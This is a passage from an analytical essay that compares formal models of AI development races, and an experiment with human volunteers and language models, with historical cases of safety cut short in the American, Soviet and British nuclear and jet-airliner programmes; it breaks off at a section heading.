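*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) uses a model to reach a different conclusion about close races. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

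Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the front-runner leads by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard gains by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the front-runner limits its safety to Δ/*e* to remove that incentive. With enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent for a lead of 0.4, 80 per cent for a lead of 0.1, and 100 per cent for no lead.

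Smaller stakes would make such a race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise that the winning firm will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half and consider money going to those causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.5 effectively falls to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster then falls from 80 to 68 per cent. States would find it harder to make such a promise credible, because no court could force the winner to share a military advantage.

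Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each have a capability anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, a third if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also take large risks if their capabilities are close.

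This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. Their parameter *m*, called *decisiveness*, measures how much a small technical lead raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by *k* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)). A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

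More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In one example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in research, when luck matters a lot, and think it is more dangerous near the end. But they assume that both states know how decisive the race is, and in practice governments may disagree about that.

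South Africa has been used to illustrate the benefits of secrecy. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The example is weak evidence for the model, since South Africa's neighbours would have had little prospect of building a bomb even if they had known about the programme.

The models give different results for close races largely because they treat time differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, with no option to wait and learn more, so a team level with its rival gains nothing from patience and can win by cutting safety slightly. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a level state can wait for a safer version and still have an even chance of winning. A bolder attempt may also fail, which makes it less tempting.

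The models also differ in what a losing state can do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner deploys its technology, so a desperate laggard cannot cause a disaster unless it overtakes the front-runner. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let the laggard deploy a crude version of the technology, which may win the race or cause a disaster even while the front-runner has better technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a variant of their model in which the loser's tests add to the danger. Both states then take less care, because each benefits less from its own caution.

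Level rivals can be reckless in *Safety Not Guaranteed* too, if a bolder version is likely enough to win. In the risk compensation example, states that draw level use their most capable versions when these carry a risk of 17 to 20 per cent, and such an attempt wins more than three times out of four. Whether a close race is dangerous therefore depends on how much safety a state would gain by waiting and how likely a bolder attempt is to win. In all three models, greater enmity never makes a race safer, and a laggard with no realistic chance of winning is less dangerous if it knows it has none.

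*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line, in which rivals who are level can hold back together, although a follower keeps racing to catch up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. It finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing laboratories.

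### Volunteers in a simulated race

The models assume that states calculate well, so it helps to see how people behave under similar incentives. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the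 prize.

Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rates of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent. They also measured willingness to take risks by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, but this did not predict Unsafe choices as they had expected. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not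 behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe more often, at a rate of 64 per cent.

The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a lead of half a step could win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win and earn 110.4 units. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the chance of a setback would be only 10 per cent, leaving expected earnings of 99 units.

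After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607) for a player in an average position whose own last choice was Safe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe choices, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

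The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296). This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When both players had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2 per step, so the player ahead was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler versions of the analysis, which assume that position has the same effect whatever the last moves were, do not give a negative coefficient.

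Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven AI language models in place of people. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could react quite differently to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Some recalled the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs, so simulated players are not yet a good substitute for human ones.

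Experiments with paid volunteers can show that a race's incentives are enough to make people take risks even without a national rivalry, but not how often governments would do the same. The volunteers risked a few pounds of their own winnings, whereas a government may risk other people's lives, and its decisions involve officials and engineers who can object. The rules also gave a laggard little to lose by gambling, because it could suffer a setback only if it caught up, while a real laggard can have an accident and still lose the race.

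The volunteers also saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A government can copy a rival's shortcut only if it knows about the shortcut, and states usually hide theirs. If the copying result applies to states at all, it probably applies best to steps a rival can see, such as a weapons test or a rocket launch.

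## The American and Soviet nuclear programmes, 1942 to 1963

The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared that Germany would build a bomb, though Germany never came close to doing so. Within months of the American programme's success, the Soviet Union was trying in earnest to catch up. Both governments exposed their own people to radiation while developing their weapons. Before testing its first bomb, the United States also had to consider whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

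### The ignition calculation

After Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might set off fusion in the air, Oppenheimer travelled from Berkeley to Compton's holiday home in Michigan to discuss it with him. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled concluding that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger, but the Trinity test went ahead without those experiments.

The fullest surviving version of the argument is a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which heats the surrounding air and may cause more fusion. Hot electrons also give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The report compares the rates of these two processes, because the burning can spread only if fusion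 supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

The three physicists had no measured fusion rate, so they assumed a deliberately high one based on the size of the nucleus. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. A bomb heats the air around it to only a few million degrees.

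The report is less confident on its last page, which leaves open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way and calls further work "highly desirable". The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks the physicists probably used similar reasoning before Trinity, but says it is unclear whether they used exactly this argument. He also quotes an October 1945 letter in which Teller told Enrico Fermi, another of the bomb's physicists, that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he may have exaggerated the earlier risk. Calculations published in 1979 showed how remote the danger was. Igniting the oceans would take both a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration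 of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen.

Ord doubts that anyone in 1945 should have fully trusted the calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He compares that calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Bravo's designers expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent much longer on their calculation than the wartime team spent on ignition, and they knew more about fusion. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition work needed to be below 1 per cent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

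It is less clear that rivalry was the reason nobody made the measurement. In March 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His objection reached General Groves, but Wellerstein is not sure that it changed anything significant. The war was over and no other country had a bomb, yet the United States went ahead with the test without making the measurement. The physicists' confidence in their theory explains this at least as well as haste does.

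### After Germany dropped out

German officials had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb*. British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Federation of American Scientists (1994) found that they made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. Ignorance of the German programme led to some dangerous work. According to Ord, American scientists studied in 1943 which radioactive materials would best poison an enemy's food, because they feared that Germany might be preparing to do the same. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely.

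Samuel Goudsmit led a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944, eight months before the Trinity test, he found firm evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos before Christmas, but the CERN Courier notes that few of his colleagues questioned whether to continue, even though it was common knowledge among them that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

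Some of the programme's leaders may never have seen Germany as the main reason for it. Rotblat, in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This would be strong evidence of a race against a future challenger, but Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, gives two reasons for caution. Rotblat's story seems not to have been public until 1985, and Rotblat's departure from the project was more complicated than the usual account suggests. Military planners were also thinking about the war in the Pacific. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, discusses an April 1945 memorandum in which Groves told the Secretary of War that Japan had always been the expected target.

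The United States started its nuclear programme because it feared a German bomb, but in 1945 the war with Japan and the coming talks with Stalin were stronger reasons to hurry.

### Mayak

The Soviet project was small during the war. Its main laboratory had about fifty scientists at the end of 1943 and twice as many a year later, according to Cochran and Norris, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council. After Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of the project and told the leading officials to "provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible time".

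Plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals. By October 1947 some 42,000 people were building it, many of them prisoners or conscripts. Kosenko (2010), in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia*, describes what happened next, drawing on survivors' memoirs and her own work as a doctor treating people the plant had irradiated.

Engineers started the first reactor on 19 June 1948 and had to shut it down a day later because some of the uranium fuel slugs had fused to the graphite around them. For the repair, the plant's director raised the workers' radiation limit from the normal 15 roentgens a year to 25, but all the reactor staff reached it before the job was finished. Managers asked for volunteers to go in again, then sent soldiers from the construction units. When the fault recurred a month later, the officials in charge of the bomb programme refused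 to let the plant shut the reactor down and ordered it to manage with the equipment it had.

In January 1949 corroded aluminium pipes made it impossible to keep running the Soviet reactor. It contained all the uranium the country had been able to collect, including slugs that inspectors had rejected as defective, so there was no replacement fuel. Beria and the other leaders decided to save what was in the reactor. Workers took out 39,000 slugs, sorted them by hand and put the usable ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, spent a night inspecting slugs through a magnifying glass after his staff had switched off one radiation alarm and made another less sensitive. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

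Fuel from a reactor is most dangerous when it first comes out. It contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 18 per cent remains after 20 days and about 0.04 per cent after 90. Mayak's rules required the fuel to cool for more than 20 days before workers dissolved it to extract the plutonium. Kosenko says the plant did not always follow these rules because it was in a hurry.

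The people who handled the dissolved fuel suffered most. Alexandr Aliev, a worker in his twenties, received 668 roentgens in six months and died of the effects less than three years after he started. A visiting scientist, Igor Petryanov-Sokolov, was shocked by the slow walk and deathly pale faces of the young women who worked with plutonium.

Thomas Rabl wrote for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012 that 17,245 workers at Mayak received overdoses between 1948 and 1958. The figure seems more precise than the records could support, and the true number may well be higher. The annual limit fell from 15 roentgens to 5 during the plant's early years, so the number depends on which limit applied. Doctors at the plant had no access to dose records before 1954, and Kosenko could find nothing about what became of the prisoners.

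From 1949 the plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank, fished and watered their gardens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Nuclear Bomb Drive Took a Vast Human Toll*, Mayak's engineers later put the total released by 1956 at 2.75 million curies, in about 74 million cubic metres of waste. Some residents received up to 350 rems a year, seventy times the limit Western experts then recommended for nuclear workers. The authorities began moving villages in 1953 and took eight years to finish.

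On 29 September 1957 a tank of more concentrated waste exploded in what became known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town. The tank's cooling system had failed without anyone noticing, and the waste had heated to 350 degrees. The blast burst a 160-tonne concrete cover and threw out 20 million curies of radioactive material. Most of it fell close to the tank, but the rest contaminated an area where 270,000 people lived, and the government evacuated more than 10,000.

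### Hurry, poverty, secrecy and Stalin

The race with the United States seems to explain only part of this. Glen Reeves, who wrote the foreword to Kosenko's account, says that leaders pressed Mayak to speed up "in order to catch up with the US", and gives the shortened cooling as his example. The historian Kate Brown agrees that Mayak's managers rushed to end the American monopoly. But she also describes managers saving money on training, buildings and radiation monitoring, and security officials keeping workers ignorant of what they were handling.

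The causes are easier to separate by considering what each precaution would have required. Longer cooling would have taken little except time, so hurry is the obvious explanation for cutting it short. Better ventilation and instruments would have required money and skilled labour, which were scarce in a country ruined by war. Warning workers would have taken almost no time or money, so secrecy explains the lack of warnings better than haste does. Some men who dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant sat on its edge without knowing the danger, and when they fell ill everyone took it for food poisoning.

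Stalin's dictatorship made all these problems worse. One former worker remembered teams of soldiers mopping up radioactive spills in visits of 10 to 20 minutes, receiving 5 roentgens each time, until fresh soldiers replaced them after three months. A government accountable to the soldiers' families would have found this much harder to do. Beria reportedly kept one list of scientists who would receive medals if the bomb worked and another of scientists who would be shot if it failed, so nobody had much reason to ask for a delay.

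Some of the harm came from ignorance. A former director of Mayak's chemical plant said that his colleagues put up with design faults because they were doing everything for the first time. This only partly excuses them, because they would have learned more with more time, and they already knew the basic danger. Before Mayak opened, Kurchatov had reported that every animal placed near an experimental reactor in tests had died, even when the reactor ran at low power.

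There is good evidence that the Soviet programme was rushed, and competition with the United States is a plausible reason, but the best statements of that link were written decades later. In his 1945 order, Stalin demanded speed and mentioned no safety rule. Officials' refusal to shut down the reactor in 1948 is the closest thing to a recorded choice of speed over safety, though Kosenko does not say what reason they gave.

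Rabl writes that after the first Soviet bomb, Moscow demanded more bombs in less time. The Soviet Union was still far behind, with about five weapons in 1950 to America's 300. But the race explains the Kyshtym accident less well than it explains the shortened cooling. Repairing a broken cooling system eight years after the first test would hardly have delayed the arsenal, and the failure to notice the fault looks more like neglect.

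### Hanford and the Green Run

America's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, also put people nearby at risk. Between 1944 and 1947 it released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, mainly because it lacked good filters and processed fuel after only a short cooling period. Managers then lengthened the cooling period and began installing filters, and emissions fell steeply. They made these improvements while no other country had a bomb, which is consistent with the idea that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution, although they had also had time to learn.

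In the Green Run of 2 and 3 December 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, when the usual time was then about three months, and let the gases out without the normal filtering. About a quarter of the fuel's original iodine-131 remained, and some 8,000 curies of it escaped, compared with around 20 in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

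By most accounts, the Air Force wanted the Green Run to test whether its instruments could detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. American officials expected the Soviet Union, which was behind and in a hurry, to be processing fuel after a short cooling time, so they copied this dangerous practice in order to measure Soviet progress. No other case from these years connects an omitted precaution so directly to a rival, but the Green Run was an intelligence experiment and did not speed up the American programme. The government did not tell people living downwind about it until 1986.

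### International control, war or more weapons

The United States had a chance to set common rules while it was the only nuclear power. During the war the physicist Niels Bohr had proposed bringing the Soviet Union into the project as a partner to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks the partnership would have lost them little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets.

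The United States then made a more formal offer, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

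Hatz reviews two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. A team led by Boudreaux argues that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame the growing hostility between the two countries, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

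The failure of the Baruch Plan is a problem for hegemonic stability theory. In 1946 the United States had about half the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs, so it was as well placed to supply a common good as any country has ever been. It could propose rules but could not make the Soviet Union accept them, and American strength was one of the reasons the Soviet Union refused. The plan was also meant to prevent nuclear war, and would not necessarily have made reactors safer.

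With no agreement in sight, some Americans kept calling for a preventive war even after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for Americans to become "aggressors for peace", which the government disowned. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in a major policy paper that year, and President Eisenhower's advisers did the same in 1954.

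The United States chose to build more powerful weapons. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and the programme led to the Castle Bravo test. Its commanders went ahead although the winds had become less favourable overnight. Fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the crew died. A preventive war would have been far worse, but a government can reject war and still respond to a rival's progress in ways that put people at risk.

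### The missile gap and Goldsboro

The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in 1957 and used the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this supposed missile gap. By September 1961 satellite photographs had reduced the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The actual number was about four, and the United States already had dozens.

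The mistaken fear led the Air Force to begin keeping some planes in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that Soviet missiles could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. One of these planes, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 after a fuel leak, killing three of its crew. It was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The parachute on one of them opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

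The fuel leak at Goldsboro could have happened without an arms race, but the rivalry explains why the aircraft was carrying nuclear bombs. The accident is therefore a good example of how fear of a shift in power can create danger even when no shift is taking place. False intelligence was not the only reason for these flights, however, since the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air until 1968, years after the missile gap had turned out to be imaginary.

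### When Washington began to share safety

Until the late 1950s the United States did little to make Soviet nuclear work safer, and it sometimes helped hide the dangers. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym explosion by 1960 but kept quiet, partly because publicity might have led Americans to ask about safety at Hanford. When the Soviet exile Zhores Medvedev revealed the disaster in 1976, American government laboratories played it down. Engineers elsewhere lost a chance to learn from the worst nuclear accident up to that time.

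The United States was more open about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials became interested in them after visitors to Europe in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, explained the principle in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it and consider something similar.

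The locks suited this kind of help because their purpose was easy to explain without revealing how a particular weapon worked. According to Hatz's review, Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation found that more complex safety technology requires close technical contact and much more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American speech influenced this.

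The timing suggests American self-interest. In 1949 a Soviet accident would have killed mainly Soviet citizens. By 1962 Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so an unauthorised launch could kill Americans too. The Cuban missile crisis that October made the danger obvious. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1971 they agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons and to warn each other of incidents that might start a war.

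| Period | Balance in nuclear weapons | Main harm or near miss | Shared safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | American monopoly | Iodine releases at Hanford, first injuries at Mayak | Baruch Plan proposed and rejected |
| 1949–1963 | Soviet Union armed but behind | Techa, Green Run, Castle Bravo, Kyshtym, Goldsboro | Principle of locks disclosed, direct link and test ban, all in 1962–63 |
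| From about 1970 | Rough parity | Chernobyl, in civil nuclear power | Agreement on accidental war, 1971 |

These periods fit the result from *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard can be more dangerous while it is some way behind than after it has caught up. They fit less well with the extension of power transition theory in which haste should peak near parity. The Soviet Union was far from parity in overall power during its most dangerous years, since its economy in 1950 was about a third the size of America's. Hegemonic stability theory also fits poorly, because the strongest shared measures came after the United States had lost its monopoly. Boudreaux's team similarly thinks the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

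The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the race, because many other things changed. Stalin died in 1953, and both countries learned how to handle radioactive materials. Average radiation doses at Mayak peaked around 1950 and then fell even as the plant produced more plutonium, so exposure was worse in the early years per bomb as well as in total. Practice and better equipment could explain much of that improvement, regardless of what the Americans were doing.

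### Chernobyl without a sprint

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. By then the Soviet Union had as large a nuclear arsenal as the United States, and no foreign rival was about to beat it to anything that depended on that reactor. The accident shows that a Soviet nuclear disaster could happen without a race.

The reactor had serious design faults. Pressing the emergency button, which should have stopped the nuclear reaction by lowering control rods, could at first speed it up. The building also lacked the outer shell that keeps radiation in at most Western plants. According to the Los Angeles Times, one ministry both ran the power stations and policed their safety, and operators seldom heard about accidents elsewhere. Only the heads of major government departments and their deputies were entitled to full accounts of Three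 Mile Island.

Chernobyl can be blamed indirectly on the arms race, but the difference between the Soviet and American records lies more in what happened afterwards. The newspaper traces the Soviet civil nuclear industry's secrecy and its preference for output over safety to the bomb programme, and notes that the reactor's design was chosen partly because it could also make plutonium. Habits formed in a hurry can persist after the hurry ends. But the American nuclear industry also grew out of a bomb programme, and Hanford had a graphite reactor that produced both plutonium and electricity without a disaster on this scale. From the 1970s the United States had a separate safety regulator, public hearings and newspapers that could report accidents, while the Soviet Union kept the arrangements it had made under Stalin long after it had caught up.

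## Britain's jet airliner and plutonium reactors, 1949 to 1958

The American and Soviet governments were both competitors and enemies, so it is hard to tell whether competition or hostility made them hurry. Britain is a useful comparison because the country that had overtaken it was its closest ally. By 1950 the American economy was about four times the size of Britain's, and the British government did not expect this to lead to war between them.

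The power transition was long over, but Britain still hoped to lead in some technologies and keep up in others. It was ahead in jet airliners but behind the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and its efforts in both fields led to famous accidents.

### The Comet's head start

During the Second World War, Britain concentrated on fighters and bombers and left most transport aircraft to the United States. American firms were therefore likely to dominate civil aviation after the war. A British government committee under Lord Brabazon started planning new airliners during the war, and one of its proposals was a jet-powered mail plane for the Atlantic. The de Havilland company developed this idea into the Comet. Britain planned to use its skill in jet engines to make American propeller airliners obsolete rather than try to match them.

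The plan worked at first. The Comet first flew in July 1949, five years before Boeing's first jet airliner prototype. On 2 May 1952 the state airline BOAC opened the world's first passenger jet service, flying the Comet from London to Johannesburg, and Pan American ordered three of a later version that October.

Jet engines burn less fuel in thin air, so the Comet cruised at up to 40,000 feet. Its cabin had to hold a greater pressure difference than any earlier airliner's, and de Havilland made parts of the skin less than a millimetre thick to save weight. Every flight made the cabin expand slightly and then contract.

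On 10 January 1954 a BOAC Comet broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets. Investigators had little wreckage and thought fire was the most likely cause, so de Havilland made dozens of modifications to guard against fire and other possible faults. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up after leaving Rome, killing 21 people, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

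The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put the fuselage of a Comet in a tank and filled both with water. Pumps raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so a crack would not make the cabin explode as it would with air inside, and engineers could see where the crack began. The cabin split after about 3,060 flights, real and simulated, from a crack near the corner of an opening in its side. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. Meanwhile the navy had recovered much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed, including a section of roof with a similar crack at the corner of an aerial window.

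The cause was metal fatigue, in which a load too small to break a part once will eventually break it through repetition.

### Was the Comet rushed?

Metal fatigue in wings had already caused fatal airliner crashes, and in 1948 Nevil Shute, who had once worked for de Havilland, published a novel about an airliner whose tail was about to fail from fatigue. But engineers worried much less about fatigue in pressure cabins. De Havilland had tested parts of the cabin at about twice the working pressure, more than the rules required, and assumed that such a strong structure would also resist fatigue.

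In 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, De Havilland tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. The result was badly misleading because the company had used the same section for earlier high-pressure tests, which had slightly stretched the metal around the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed these stretched areas, which made cracks much slower to form. The cabins of the Comets in service had never been put under such high pressure, so they didn't have this protection.

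The original design therefore seems to reflect poor understanding more than haste. De Havilland could have tested a complete cabin for fatigue before 1952, so the Comet partly meets the definition of unsafe deployment. But no regulator required such a test, and the company might have repeated its mistake of testing a cabin that it had already overloaded.

The Comet's return to flight in March 1954 is harder to defend. Everyone involved knew that an aircraft had broken up and that nobody had established why. Waiting would have helped, because more wreckage was still coming up from the sea. The court of inquiry under Lord Cohen nevertheless blamed nobody for letting flights resume. Competition with the United States made a long grounding more costly, but BOAC was losing money on idle aircraft and would have wanted them back in the air even without American competition.

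Boeing benefited from the inquiry's public findings, but it had also learned from building large jet bombers. Its 707 had a thicker skin, rounded windows and internal straps to stop cracks from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later said that American manufacturers had privately admitted that the same thing would have happened to them if the Comet had not come first. A redesigned Comet began flying the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but the American aircraft was larger and sold far better.

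In many race models a state learns only from its own research. Here the front-runner discovered the hazard through accidents that killed its own passengers, and the laggard learned about it while losing almost nothing. A front-runner that expects this has less to gain from being first, though it may not realize this until after the accident.

### Windscale without American help

British scientists had helped the United States build the wartime atomic bomb, and the British government expected the partnership to continue. The US Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build a bomb alone. To make the plutonium, engineers built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the coast of north-west England.

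Each pile was a block of graphite with 3,440 horizontal channels for uranium fuel. The graphite slowed the neutrons released when uranium atoms split, which kept the chain reaction going. The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors with water, but if the water supply failed, the reaction could speed up and melt the fuel. Britain did not have enough land to leave a safe distance around such a reactor, according to *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025). American siting rules would have excluded the whole of England and Wales. British engineers chose to blow air through the core and up a tall chimney, which seemed safer and quicker. Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the plant, estimated that it would also cost 40 per cent less.

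The loss of American help under the McMahon Act left the designers short of information about graphite. In 1948 Walter Zinn, an American reactor scientist, visited Britain and told them in which direction graphite expands when neutrons hit it. They redid their calculations and found that the piles, already under construction, would not work, so they had to redesign the core. Edward Teller also visited that year and warned them that energy stored in the graphite might set fire to the fuel. The designers thought this risk was slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

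A late change to the fuel cartridges may be an early sign of hurry. The cartridges were uranium rods in aluminium cans with fins to carry away heat. Aluminium absorbs neutrons, and late calculations showed that the first pile might contain too much of it to run properly. In August and September 1950, weeks before the pile started up, workers at Windscale clipped a strip a sixteenth of an inch wide from each of about a million fins.

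The trimming of the fins in 1950 was meant to make the reactor work, so Russell goes too far in *Britain's Chernobyl?* by treating it as a case of operators circumventing a safety measure to save time. Smaller fins do carry away less heat, but the fire came seven years later. Some popular accounts say that the plant cut the fins again in the 1950s to make more material for hydrogen bombs, but this is much less well documented than the 1950 trimming.

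The builders also added expensive filters to the reactor chimneys during the rush. Terence Price, a young physicist, had worried that a fire could send radioactive dust up the chimneys. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him: "Don’t be so silly lad." But John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, insisted on filters after a visit to the United States, where he learned of uranium particles near a similar reactor. The chimneys were already going up, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". Cockcroft was right to want filters, but part of his reason was mistaken, because the American particles later turned out to have come from a different plant.

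### Tritium before a test ban

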